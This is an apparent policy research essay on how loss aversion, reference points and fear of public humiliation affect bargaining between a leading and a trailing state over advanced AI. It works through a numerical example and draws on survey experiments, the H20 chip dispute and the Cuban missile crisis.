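Reframing can thus replace part of a concession. If the leading state could move its rival's reference point from 0.8 to 0.5, it would save about 0.08 a year. When δ is 0.9, those savings over all future years are worth 0.8 of one year's stake. The leading state would still have to guarantee its rival 0.27, and after the advance it will be tempted to give only 0.15. Of the four governments in the table, only the one that has already accepted 0.15 as its reference point would keep the peace without a guarantee.

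Loss aversion can also restrain a state, because defeat is a loss too. A government that measures gains and losses from a reference point of 0.5 and weights them equally would demand 0.35. Doubling the weight on losses lowers its demand to 0.27, because defeat would then hurt it more than victory would please it. A government with a reference point of 0.8 feels entitled to everything victory could bring. No outcome counts as a gain for it, so the extra weight doesn't change its demand, and loss aversion doesn't restrain it as it usually would.

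After the advance, the trailing state's chance of winning is 0.35. By the same formula, it would demand a share of 0.13 if it measured losses from an equal share and 0.19 if it measured them from 0.8. An offer of 0.15 would satisfy it only in the first case. On these numbers, pressure for war that outlasts the advance suggests that the trailing state feels entitled to much more than an equal share.

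The leading state also has a reference point. *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining* (Maresca, 2025) applies prospect theory to both sides in Fearon's model. When each side measures gains and losses from its own preferred outcome, war can become unavoidable even without private information or a commitment problem. Weighting losses more heavily than gains cannot make war unavoidable by itself, but it does narrow the bargaining range. With an even chance of winning, costs of 0.2 for each side and a loss weight of 2, the range shrinks from 0.30–0.70 to 0.40–0.60.

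That narrowing occurs because Maresca's model subtracts the cost of war separately instead of counting it as a loss. In the running example, the damage is part of the loss, so giving losses more weight makes war less attractive. The running example should better describe leaders who think of bombed cities as losses, while Maresca's model may better describe those who see the cost as a budget item.

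Diminishing sensitivity combined with clashing reference points is more dangerous. If both states in the running example measure gains and losses from 0.8, each demands 0.35, which still leaves room for a settlement. But if war did each of them only 0.02 of damage instead of 0.2, the winner would be left with 0.98. If both measured from that, each would demand about 0.53, more than half the stake, and no division could satisfy both. Maresca proves that when each side feels entitled to everything, there is always a level of damage low enough to make a settlement impossible. Such a clash is therefore more likely to cause sabotage that does both sides little damage than open war between nuclear powers.

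### Settling expectations early

Because people get used to gains quickly, states can most easily agree to share a lead before any of them has one. The gains from advanced AI still look like a future surplus, and Levy expects states to cooperate more easily in dividing gains than in dividing losses. The players in Jiang and colleagues' experiment also fought less when the pie was growing. After the advance, the leading state would be giving up something it had come to regard as its own.

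An early agreement also creates expectations that the leading state has to meet. Livneh (2020), in *Overcoming the Loss Aversion Obstacle in Negotiation*, points out that receiving $100 feels like a loss to someone who expected $200. A leading state that announces a share of 0.40 and later delivers 0.30 may face an angrier rival than if it had promised 0.30 from the start. Officials should therefore be careful with large, vague promises about AI benefiting everyone.

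Negotiators can present limits as ways for each side to keep what it has. Levy suggests that states cooperate more readily in not taking from a common resource than in contributing to a shared good, because contributing means giving something up, while not taking only means forgoing a gain. Similarly, a government that accepts a cap on future training runs forgoes a gain, while one ordered to dismantle a working data centre takes a loss. Such caps will be easier to agree on before anyone has built the systems they forbid.

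The same reasoning affects which concessions to offer. Livneh argues that cancelling a loss is worth more to the other side than adding a gain of the same size. If the trailing state fears for its nuclear deterrent, a believable promise not to use AI against its submarines and missile launchers may be worth more to it than extra money for its hospitals. Likewise, the leading state should make its demands in areas where the trailing state expects to gain. It might ask the trailing state to accept a smaller increase in its supply of chips, but not to return chips it already has.

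Livneh also recommends exit points, dates on which a party may leave an agreement. These make it easier to sign. Once the agreement is in force, leaving means giving up its benefits, so loss aversion helps keep the parties in it. In an AI agreement, only the trailing state should probably have the right to leave, since the leading state could otherwise withdraw just after its advance.

### Avoiding "winner takes all"

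What leaders say in public can push both sides towards the most dangerous reference point. If they say that the winner of the AI race takes everything, they encourage their own officials to count anything less than victory as a loss, and they tell the rival that second place is worth nothing.

The slogan makes the loss sound certain as well as total. Kahneman and Renshon argue that people gamble to avoid a certain loss largely because they give extra weight to certain outcomes. If leaders do the same, a trailing government that regards its decline as certain would demand more than the figures in the table, which omit this effect. A leading government could reasonably say that AI will develop at different speeds in many fields and that several countries will benefit, provided it believes this and its policies don't contradict it.

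Another of Livneh's techniques, weakening someone's attachment to the present by showing that things will get worse anyway, could be dangerous here. A company that learns it will lose a contract may lower its expectations and accept a modest settlement. A trailing state that learns its decline is unavoidable may eventually do the same, and the first row of the table shows how much this would help. But accepting the decline can take years, and the state may attack in the meantime.

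### How large and how general the effect is

Laboratory evidence for loss aversion is fairly strong. Kahneman and Renshon describe an experiment in which people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to sell it, while people choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.50. Levy's review of work up to the mid-1990s reports that selling prices were typically about twice buying prices. The gap was large for mugs and wetlands and small for lottery tickets, and competition or experience in markets sometimes reduced it. Kahneman and Renshon add that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were less prone to loss aversion.

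The advice depends on how strong loss aversion is. In the running example, a government that measures from an equal share accepts less than the rationalist 0.30 only if it weighs losses more than about 1.4 times as heavily as gains. At 1.5 times, it would accept 0.29, so loss aversion would hardly restrain it. Career diplomats who have traded concessions for decades might resemble the experienced traders. If so, a leading state should not count on their caution.

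Higher stakes don't seem to make people fully rational. Levy describes an experiment in which Chinese students could earn three times their normal monthly income in one session. The large rewards had some effect on their willingness to take risks, but the students still gave too much weight to small probabilities. Levy also notes that people's usual preference for gambling to avoid losses may not hold when the possible loss is catastrophic. This exception is important for nuclear powers, but it favours restraint only if leaders take a small chance of nuclear war seriously instead of treating it as zero.

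*Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* offers some evidence that policymakers are loss-averse. It examines 100 disputes that the United States began under Section 301, a law that allows it to retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. American policymakers were more resolute when trying to avoid losses than when seeking gains. But industries that are losing sales may lobby harder than industries hoping for new ones, so the officials need not have been loss-averse themselves. Levy similarly argues that if voters punish failure more than they reward success, even perfectly rational leaders will act as if they were loss-averse.

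### Levy's doubts about applying it to states

Maresca cites Levy's 1996 article, *Loss Aversion, Framing, and Bargaining*, as evidence that these biases affect real decisions. Levy himself was more cautious a year later. He thought the experiments had held up well against criticism, but he had serious doubts about applying them to international politics.

In a typical experiment, a person chooses once between a certain outcome and a gamble with known odds, and nobody else's choice affects the result. Governments rarely have a certain option. A trailing state that doesn't attack may still face a later war or a broken promise, or may find its rival less dominant than it feared. Since peace is also a gamble, it is unclear which choice a risk-seeking government would prefer. The "certain" shares in the table are certain only if the leading state has solved the commitment problem.

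The reference point is also hard to identify. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein may have quickly come to regard Kuwait as his and refused to withdraw because withdrawal would have felt like a loss. Or he may have taken the situation before the invasion as his reference point, found it intolerable, and judged war worth the risk. Levy argues that the two explanations are hard to tell apart without independent evidence of how Saddam saw his choice. It is circular to infer a loss frame from reckless behaviour and then use that frame to explain the behaviour.

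Levy also notes that groups sometimes take more risks than their members would individually and sometimes fewer. Officials who disagree about policy may argue about the reference point, because a concession is easier to accept when they see it as a forgone gain rather than a loss. In Saddam's Iraq it may be enough to understand Saddam, but elsewhere an outsider would need to know whose view of the offer will prevail.

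### Whether outsiders can move a reference point

A leading state has little control over how its rival sees an offer. Livneh cites a case in which framing had a very large effect. More than 85 percent of people became organ donors when they had to tick a box to refuse, compared with less than 15 percent when they had to tick a box to agree. But the form's designers could choose how to present that decision, while a foreign government can't choose how an offer is presented in the trailing state's internal debate. Livneh also reports that framing made no difference in some other settings, such as tax payments and several health care decisions.

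People also tend to value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary, a bias that Kahneman and Renshon call reactive devaluation. When a leading state tells its rival to be content with what it has, the advice is self-serving and will probably sound that way. The leading state may do better to build on an offer the rival has already made, as Livneh recommends, or to let a neutral government propose the comparison. But Levy reports Jervis's warning that the apparent link between frames and preferences may be spurious. A nationalist party's ideology, for example, might lead it both to demand parity and to favour an attack, in which case persuading it to stop talking about parity would not make it less willing to fight.

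Governments can also pretend to hold a reference point. Levy suggests that a negotiator may describe a concession as a painful loss to get more for it. The trailing state gains from appearing attached to an equal share even if it would privately be satisfied with 0.20. The leading state should therefore compare what the rival's diplomats say with what the rival's government said before negotiations began and, if possible, with how its officials have described their country's position to each other.

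Despite these objections, the leading state's actions affect which comparisons look reasonable. If it keeps its promises for several years, the trailing state may come to see its guaranteed share as normal, and officials there who favour peace will be able to cite that record. Levy asked in 1997 which tactics governments use to move an adversary's reference point and how well they work. The Section 301 study and the Montreal Protocol case do not answer that question, because both examined how governments behaved under a given frame, and neither involved AI.

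The leading state has more influence over its own reference point than over the trailing state's. Livneh observes that negotiators often have to persuade their own side to accept an agreement and can use the same techniques to do so. Before the advance, a government could decide to trade part of its lead for security, record that part in its budget as something it will give up, and avoid telling voters that the whole lead belongs to them. If Kahneman and Renshon are right about goods held for exchange, its successors should then find that part less painful to give up.

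## Letting a government back down without public humiliation

A trailing government may think an offer is fair and still reject it because accepting it in public would look like surrender. Its citizens might punish it for retreating, and other states might conclude that it gives in to pressure. Its leaders might also be too angry to accept. The leading state can often make acceptance easier, without improving the terms, by changing how the two governments reach and announce the agreement.

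### What a public climbdown costs

In the running example, the trailing state needs a guaranteed 0.30 a year, worth 3.0 over all future years, to do as well as it would by attacking. Suppose that accepting this share under public pressure would humiliate the trailing state's leaders, and that they would find this as bad as losing 0.5, half of one year's stake. The offer would then have to be worth 3.5, or 0.35 a year. The leading state could offer 0.05 a year less if it spared its rival the humiliation.

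Losing a war is humiliating too, which should restrain leaders who care about their standing. If the humiliation of defeat lowers their payoff by 1.0, an attack with an even chance of failure is worth 3.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.5. The two effects then cancel, and 0.30 is enough again. Humiliation is therefore most dangerous when leaders are confident of winning or can try sabotage that nobody will notice if it fails.

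A rationalist can treat the fear of looking weak abroad as an ordinary disadvantage of backing down, as Fearon does. Punishment at home is another for a leader who wants to stay in office. It is harder to explain why citizens would punish a leader who got good terms. They may reasonably conclude that the leader is incompetent or has damaged the country's reputation, or they may simply feel insulted.

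Explaining anger requires psychology, because anger can lead people to accept losses for revenge that brings them no later benefit. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) use "reputation" for the calculated reasons to stand firm and "honor" for the emotional and cultural ones. They count humiliation among the emotional processes, citing Barnhart's work on it. They doubt that researchers can yet separate reputation from honor, since a government that wants to look tough may benefit from seeming obsessed with its honor. President Andrew Jackson, for example, was famous for his temper, but a friend and biographer wrote that he made his anger serve his purposes.

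A rationalist model can include anger if it is predictable. In *Provocation, Bargaining, and War*, Cho, Haynes and Yoder (2024) model bargaining in which one state's signals of resolve make the other more resolved. They find that provocation can make these signals more credible, presumably because a bluffing state has more reason to avoid angering its rival. A threat could therefore convince the trailing state that its rival is serious but also make it less willing to give in.

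### How an incident hardens opinion

History offers many apparent cases of provocation. Dafoe and colleagues recall that Bismarck edited the report of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador to make it read like an insult, and France declared war. But countries already heading for war also tend to insult each other, so such cases can't show how much the insult mattered.

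To isolate the effect, the researchers surveyed 1,761 Americans online in February 2016 about a dispute with China over American military access to the East China Sea. Some respondents read only the background, while others also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. The table compares these two groups.

| Respondents willing to | Background only | Plane shot down |
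|---|---|---|
| Use military force | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic costs | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |

These changes could reflect a rational judgment instead of wounded pride, since respondents who read about the attack also thought China's intentions were more aggressive. The researchers therefore told two more groups about a Chinese plane that made dangerous passes near an American one. In one version the planes collided and the American pilot died, and in the other they narrowly missed. The two groups had similar views of China's intentions and strength, but 58 percent supported force after the collision, compared with 46 percent after the near miss. The collision also made respondents more willing to accept economic costs, but its effects on their tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were not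 statistically significant.

Another group read about a pilot who died in a storm in the line of duty, which had no detectable effect on their opinions. A loss therefore seems to harden opinion only when another state caused it.

The attack had about six to ten times as much effect as telling respondents that the United States was militarily superior rather than inferior in the area. This result fits poorly with theories that explain war by the balance of power, although one sentence about military strength may not have made much impression on respondents.

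A trailing state that kills people in a preventive attack should therefore expect its enemy to become more determined. Dafoe and colleagues think provocation could explain swings in opinion as large as the one in the United States after Pearl Harbor. They conclude from their historical cases that incidents provoke more when they are fatal, public, deliberate or disrespectful, and when nobody apologises. Covert sabotage that kills no one avoids most of these features, which is another reason a government might prefer it to an air raid.

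### What Chinese citizens would accept

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) reports the experiment most relevant to a Chinese retreat. In 2015, respondents in China considered a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader made concessions. The researchers compared baseline support for conceding with approval when the leader used one of five strategies.

| What the leader did | Approval compared with the baseline |
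|---|---|
| Pledged economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| Appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country | Higher |
| Cited the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher |
| Accepted United Nations mediation | Higher |
| Backed down in the face of US military threats | Lower |

Approval fell most among nationalists and hawks when the leader gave in to American threats. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, American threats meant to make them back down could make it even harder for them to do so. Threats may still work, since a leader might accept lower approval to avoid a war with the United States. The survey asked citizens to judge a retreat and didn't test whether leaders would choose one.

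A government's earlier statements also affect how its public judges a retreat. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turn out to be empty. A leading state should therefore try to make its offer before its rival explicitly threatens force, and it can ignore many vague threats.

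Weiss and Dafoe also found that approval rose when the government presented restraint now as a way to succeed later, or recalled past injustices by foreigners. The second result is surprising because reminders of old humiliations might be expected to make people want revenge, and other work suggests they sometimes do. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (2022), Dafoe, Liu and colleagues used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment to argue that leaders who invoke foreign provocations, including remembered ones, face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. Both findings could hold if a painful memory supports patience when leaders use it to explain why the country should build up its strength first, but creates pressure to act when they use it to accuse a rival of doing the same thing again.

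Taiwan may be a harder case than a dispute with Japan because so much Chinese nationalism centres on it. Even so, a survey of 2,506 mainland Chinese adults between late October 2025 and early January 2026 found neither a clear mandate for attacking the island nor a clear pacifist majority, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). If force became necessary to stop Taiwan from declaring independence, most respondents preferred economic sanctions or limited operations against its offshore islands to a full-scale war. Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, also argues that Chinese support for hawkish policies is conditional and can dwindle, which gives leaders a reason to back down.

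Leaders may react differently from the citizens surveyed because they have secret information, face rivals inside the government and bear responsibility for the result. Weiss compared five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites and found that the internet users and elites were even more hawkish than the general public. A justification for backing down that satisfies most citizens could therefore fail with the officials who advise on an attack.

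Respondents may not be candid, either. China Leadership Monitor describes how people who get a survey link on their phone can't tell who is behind it or whether the government can see their answers. This affects experiments less than ordinary polls, because if everyone overstates their approval by the same amount, the difference between two randomly chosen groups is still accurate. But people may be especially reluctant to criticise a leader for some actions, such as giving in to a foreign power, and an experiment would then understate how unpopular those actions are.

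None of these scenarios involved AI. A government gives up a maritime claim once, but a government that accepts permanent second place in AI may have to defend that decision every time its rival announces a new system.

### How foreigners react to Chinese anger

Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out that the Chinese government often says public nationalism limits its room for compromise. It has a reason to exaggerate this, so outsiders look for evidence that is harder to fake. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that anti-foreign protests provide some. Protests are risky for an authoritarian government and damaging to suppress, so letting them go ahead suggests it is prepared to stand firm, while stifling them suggests it wants room to compromise.

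Public anger may convince foreigners of a government's resolve and still fail to win concessions from them. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts in the United States, Britain, Australia and six Asian countries or territories. They read about a crisis between China and their own country that the two governments were handling in private. In the next stage, Beijing issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and permitted street demonstrations. The experts then thought China more likely to use force or economic punishment and less likely to back down. But they were more likely to respond by favouring military action and standing firm than by favouring caution and compromise.

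American experts were at first the most confident that China would back down, and they were among those most likely to change their minds. Washington may therefore underestimate Chinese resolve while talks stay private, but making the crisis public also makes American experts less inclined to compromise. Chubb recommends that China and its counterparts agree on principles for releasing information during a crisis.

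Bluster that helps a government justify backing down to its own public could thus make its rival less willing to let it back down. The two sides may also interpret the same words differently. Before Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, the editor of a Chinese state tabloid raised the possibility of shooting down her plane. She went anyway, and China then held military exercises around the island and fired dozens of ballistic missiles into the sea. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues note in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (2026) that many foreign observers saw the exercises as proof that China was ready to fight, while others saw them as proof that it would not carry out its threats.

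Chubb and colleagues surveyed 13,051 people in 11 of China's neighbours and found that those who disliked China saw it as more resolved. Their feelings about China predicted their answers about as well as their views of its military and economic power did. The survey can't show whether the dislike came first, since people may dislike a country because they expect it to attack. But it suggests that the citizens who take Chinese threats most seriously may also be the most opposed to compromise.

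### The H20 chips

An episode in the summer of 2025 shows how hard it is to tell whether an insult changed a government's behaviour. The United States had blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20 AI chip in April, but reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, then said on CNBC that the United States wanted to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", as Fortune (2025) reported. He added that China was not getting America's best, second-best or even third-best products. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* notes that "addicted" has strong cultural overtones in China, probably because of the nineteenth-century opium trade.

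Chinese regulators soon discouraged companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had prompted this. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements* also presents the remarks as the motive. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* reports that the internet regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry worked together to promote Chinese chips after the interview. Both articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they do not independently confirm it. Fudzilla quotes a weaker claim from one source close to the regulators, who said the speech had given them "one more reason" to steer companies towards domestic chips.

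Security fears are another possible explanation. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over concerns that others could track the chips. *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas* (Miller) adds that Beijing ordered an investigation into whether the chips had "loopholes and back doors". Because the summons came after the interview, we can't tell from the order of events whether the security concerns were sincere or a pretext.

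Beijing also wanted to support its own chip industry. Fortune judged that Huawei's AI chips still trailed Nvidia's most advanced products but compared well with what Nvidia was selling in China, so Chinese buyers gave up less by choosing domestic chips. The restrictions also continued after the remarks. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) described a report that in September the internet regulator had asked leading technology companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip. China reportedly banned yet another Nvidia chip in May 2026, during a state visit by President Trump, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*.

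The remarks probably strengthened a policy that Beijing already had other reasons to pursue. They may have done so without offending anyone, because they also revealed that the United States wanted China to become dependent on its technology, which could itself lead Beijing to buy fewer chips. The same ambiguity affects the experiment with the plane that China shot down, and here there is no collision or near miss to resolve it. Either way, if a leading state offers chips as a form of benefit-sharing and its officials say publicly that the purpose is dependence, the offer loses much of its value.

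### Terms a rival can defend at home

An agreement is easier to defend when it places the same kind of obligation on both sides. A pledge that "neither government will sabotage the other's AI facilities" restricts the trailing state as much as "China will stop probing American data centres", but does not single it out as the offender. The Star reports that equal treatment matters to the Chinese public in trade disputes with the United States, and that survey researchers described the public as "ready to deal but not back down". But equal wording can't hide very unequal terms for long, and a government that claimed to have won parity may face more anger when its citizens learn otherwise.

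A proposal from a third party lets both governments accept terms that neither could accept from the other. The UN mediation result and the tendency to undervalue an adversary's offers both support this. The two governments can work out the terms themselves in private and ask a neutral state to propose them, although a leak would then embarrass both.

The leading state also has to avoid claiming victory, which is difficult for a president who needs credit for the agreement at home. Before signing, officials should agree on what each side will announce, including an achievement each leader can point to. This is less risky than hiding a concession, as the United States did when it traded away its missiles in Turkey during the Cuban missile crisis. The leading state should also be careful about calling a rival's actions provocations. The 2022 study found that such language makes it harder for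 Chinese leaders to show restraint, and it may do the same for American ones.

The trailing state's leader has to explain a retreat to the public, and a foreign government can help by offering benefits the leader can point to. A joint medical programme or a delivery of chips lets the leader say that restraint is helping the country's development. The leading state may also have to tolerate some retaliation. In Quek and Johnston's experiment, pledging sanctions instead of force made a government's retreat more popular. A trailing government might therefore call off a sabotage operation while announcing new restrictions on mineral exports. If the leading state responds by doubling its tariffs, it could make this way of backing down unworkable.

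Sometimes the leading state will still need to make a threat. Suppose it threatens retaliation that would increase the trailing state's war damage from 0.2 to 0.25 a year. An attack would then be worth 0.25 a year to the trailing state, so a guaranteed share of 0.25 should be enough to prevent it. But if the trailing state's leaders would lose more than 0.5 by giving in to a public threat, they will demand over 0.30, which is more than they would have accepted without the threat. Making the same threat privately may keep most of its deterrent effect and cause much less humiliation.

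A threat also needs a believable promise that the leading state will hold back if its rival complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes threats more credible but assurances less so, so powerful states need a reputation for restraint. A government that humiliates a rival after it complies damages this reputation with that rival and possibly with other states.

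Asking officials to imagine the rival's point of view may not be enough to get the wording right. Parallel experiments in China and the United States, summarised by the University of Hong Kong, found that this exercise can backfire when people feel their identity or goals are threatened. It is probably safer to show a draft to people who know the rival's politics well and ask them how the rival government's harshest domestic critics would describe it.

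### Signs that the approach is failing

The clearest warning sign is a shift from vague threats to an explicit one, especially with a deadline, because Chinese citizens punish inaction more after explicit threats. It is also a bad sign if the trailing government starts allowing protests it would previously have stopped, or if state media describe the proposed agreement as the latest in a long history of foreign abuses without mentioning any benefit from patience.

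Some signs come from within the leading state. An official may boast on television about what the rival gave up, or legislators may demand that the rival admit wrongdoing before it receives anything. The leading state could help by correcting such remarks quickly, since an apology usually makes an incident less provocative. Silence may suggest that the official stated the government's real policy.

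A government can also say it needs to save face when it really wants better terms. The leading state can test this by offering the same share confidentially, with reciprocal wording and a mediator the rival has chosen. If the rival still refuses, and its officials privately object to the size of the share or ask who will enforce the deal, humiliation is probably not the main obstacle. Rewording the offer further is then unlikely to produce an agreement.

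## Where the two sets of advice conflict and how to choose

Some of the two theories' recommendations conflict. For example, a public promise is harder to break than a private one, but the publicity may humiliate the state that accepts it. Five such conflicts are likely to come up in a dispute over AI.

### Public promises and quiet concessions

Rationalists usually tell leaders to make commitments in public, because breaking them then hurts the leaders politically. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that the threatened government has an audience at home too. In his model, a private threat is less credible than a public one, but the threatened government's leaders can give in to it without being punished at home. The two effects can balance, so that a private threat works as well as a public one. Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada.

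Concessions raise the same choice between publicity and secrecy, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who reported the conversation in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Kennedy offered a pledge not to invade Cuba in return for an end to the missile bases. When Dobrynin asked about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, Kennedy said that the president was ready to withdraw them too, but that this would take at least four or five months and the president could say nothing about it in public. NATO had formally approved the missiles, and announcing a unilateral withdrawal would have damaged the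 alliance. An open trade would also have looked like giving in to blackmail, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

Secrecy let the president make an offer he could not have made openly, at a time when his brother feared that events were getting out of control. But the offer may not have been necessary. Evidence from Russian archives suggests that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was preparing to accept the no-invasion pledge without the removal of the missiles in Turkey. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly therefore argues that the pledge mattered more than the trade.

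The secrecy also protected Kennedy's standing more than Khrushchev's. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how Khrushchev presented his retreat to his colleagues as a victory that had strengthened Cuba and prevented an American attack. But he couldn't tell his public what he had won in Turkey. A secret share of the gains from AI would likewise not help the leaders of a trailing state defend their restraint at home.

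Because the promise was secret, the Soviet government had almost no way to enforce it and had only Kennedy's word as a guarantee. Khrushchev tried to confirm the promise in a private letter, in which he accepted that Kennedy could not discuss the matter openly. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts how Robert Kennedy returned the letter the day after receiving it. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy feared such a letter might surface one day and ruin his career.

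Only nine American officials knew about the deal, as Burr and Nuti show in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them, so the promise might not have survived a change of president. The secretaries of state and defence told Congress there had been no deal. State Department officials unaware of it argued for postponing the withdrawal, and the Turkish military was reluctant to cooperate. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2023) show that the White House reversed planned cuts in military aid to win Turkey over. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, just under six months after Kennedy made the promise.

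The United States probably kept its word because it gave up little by doing so. The Jupiter missiles were obsolete, submarines could replace them, and removing them took only months. But a promise to share the gains from AI would have to last through several presidencies, and each year the leading state might have more to gain by breaking it.

In the running example, a secret promise prevents an attack only if the trailing state believes there is at least a 75 percent chance that its rival will keep it. A guaranteed 0.30 a year was enough to prevent an attack, but public humiliation raised the amount needed to 0.35. Offering the 0.35 secretly avoids the humiliation, but the trailing state can expect only 0.15 if its rival breaks the promise. At a 75 percent chance, the offer is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.30, which is just enough.

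Private statements can have some influence on a rival. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min, 2018) used machine learning to analyse more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–1963. It found that private Soviet statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, but that actions affected it most. The evidence is about resolve rather than promises, but it suggests combining a private promise with an act the rival can see.

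A leading state and its rival could therefore promise publicly not to attack each other's AI facilities and put the payments, which would be embarrassing, in a confidential annex. A neutral government could hold a signed copy and publish it if either side broke the agreement. A few legislators from each main party should also know about the annex, so that it doesn't depend on one president. More people could then leak it, so its terms should be ones that both governments could defend in public.

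### Telling a rival that it is behind

A disclosure can correct a dangerous mistake, but it can also show the world that the rival is weaker than it has claimed. Khrushchev, for example, had boasted about Soviet missiles, but satellites showed that the United States was far ahead. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defence, said so in a widely publicised speech.

The speech corrected the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, that belief had raised tensions and contributed to the decision to put American missiles in Europe. But President Kennedy's officials also began to boast about their advantage and hint that they might use nuclear weapons first. Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* describes Khrushchev as "stung" by this when, in the spring of 1962, he came up with the idea of sending missiles to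 Cuba.

Khrushchev may have put missiles in Cuba for reasons other than injured pride. Long-range missiles would have taken a decade and the Soviet Union could hardly afford them, but medium-range missiles in Cuba would threaten the United States much sooner. A leader who didn't mind the embarrassment might have made the same choice, especially after hearing hints of a first strike. We therefore can't tell from this case how much the public display of Soviet inferiority mattered. But Washington could have released the figures without the boasts and hints, which added little information and gave Khrushchev more to fear.

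A neutral evaluator could test both states' AI models and tell the two governments only whether each state had passed the thresholds that trigger a payment or a safeguard under their agreement. This would give the governments the information they need without a published ranking. The trailing state's leaders would still learn that they were behind, so the arrangement would spare them public embarrassment without changing what they count as a loss. It would also work badly if only one state had passed a threshold and journalists found out, so the two governments should agree beforehand on what they will say if that happens.

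### Gifts, trades and dependence

A leading state would like to share benefits in a form it can withdraw if its rival misuses them. The rival may see this arrangement as dependence, and may see benefits it did nothing to earn as charity. American officials' remarks about addicting Chinese developers to American chips made the fear of dependence look reasonable.

The removal of the Jupiters also shows that a recipient can object to a replacement that seems better. The United States told Turkey and Italy that it was modernising their defences by replacing the missiles with Polaris submarines, which were much harder to destroy. Turkey's defence minister, İlhami Sancar, warned that the change would hurt morale and his country's confidence in the United States. Turkey then asked for submarines with full Turkish crews, as Burr and Nuti report, and Washington refused.

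Instead, the United States offered Turkish officers a role in choosing targets, delivered fighter-bombers early, and sent a submarine to the port of Izmir to make a weapon hidden at sea feel less remote. Italy was easier to persuade. The American ambassador there had suggested consulting Italy as a major power and treating the withdrawal as an Italian contribution to better East-West relations.

Turkish officials may have cared about status, but they may also have worried that the United States could withdraw a submarine more easily than it could close a missile base. That second worry would be a commitment problem. Greater control over the weapons would have helped with both concerns. But Turkey and Italy were American allies, and a rival given the same control might use it against the country that granted it.

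Making the benefit part of a trade avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose the trailing state values a gift at only 80 percent of its normal worth because it looks like charity. The leading state would then have to give 0.375 a year to provide the necessary 0.30. If it instead delivers 0.35 in exchange for electricity, minerals or research worth 0.05, the trailing state gains a net 0.30, and its leaders can say they gave something in return.

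The trailing state should also be able to choose the joint projects and appoint some of the people who run them. The leading state can keep control of the most dangerous items, such as model weights, while giving up control of money or medical technology. If it insists on being able to switch off everything it provides, its rival will probably treat the benefits as temporary.

### Warnings that leave a way out

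Rationalists favour clear warnings because a rival that underestimates the leading state's resolve may attack by mistake. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a private warning can convey resolve, because a threat may damage the whole relationship between two states and a government that cares little about the issue has a reason not to make one. According to loss-aversion theories, however, a threat gives the trailing state another loss to fear and may make a gamble more attractive.

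Pauly argues that threats can also fail because the target lacks a believable assurance that it will escape punishment if it complies, a reason that has little to do with psychology. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to *The Art of Coercion*, he reports that American threats have succeeded in only 18, 29 or 31 percent of cases, depending on the study. Many scholars blame threats that are too weak or not credible enough. But the steps that make a threat more believable, such as mobilising forces or building a coalition, often make the assurance less believable. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma, and in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) he describes coercive assurance as a type of commitment problem.

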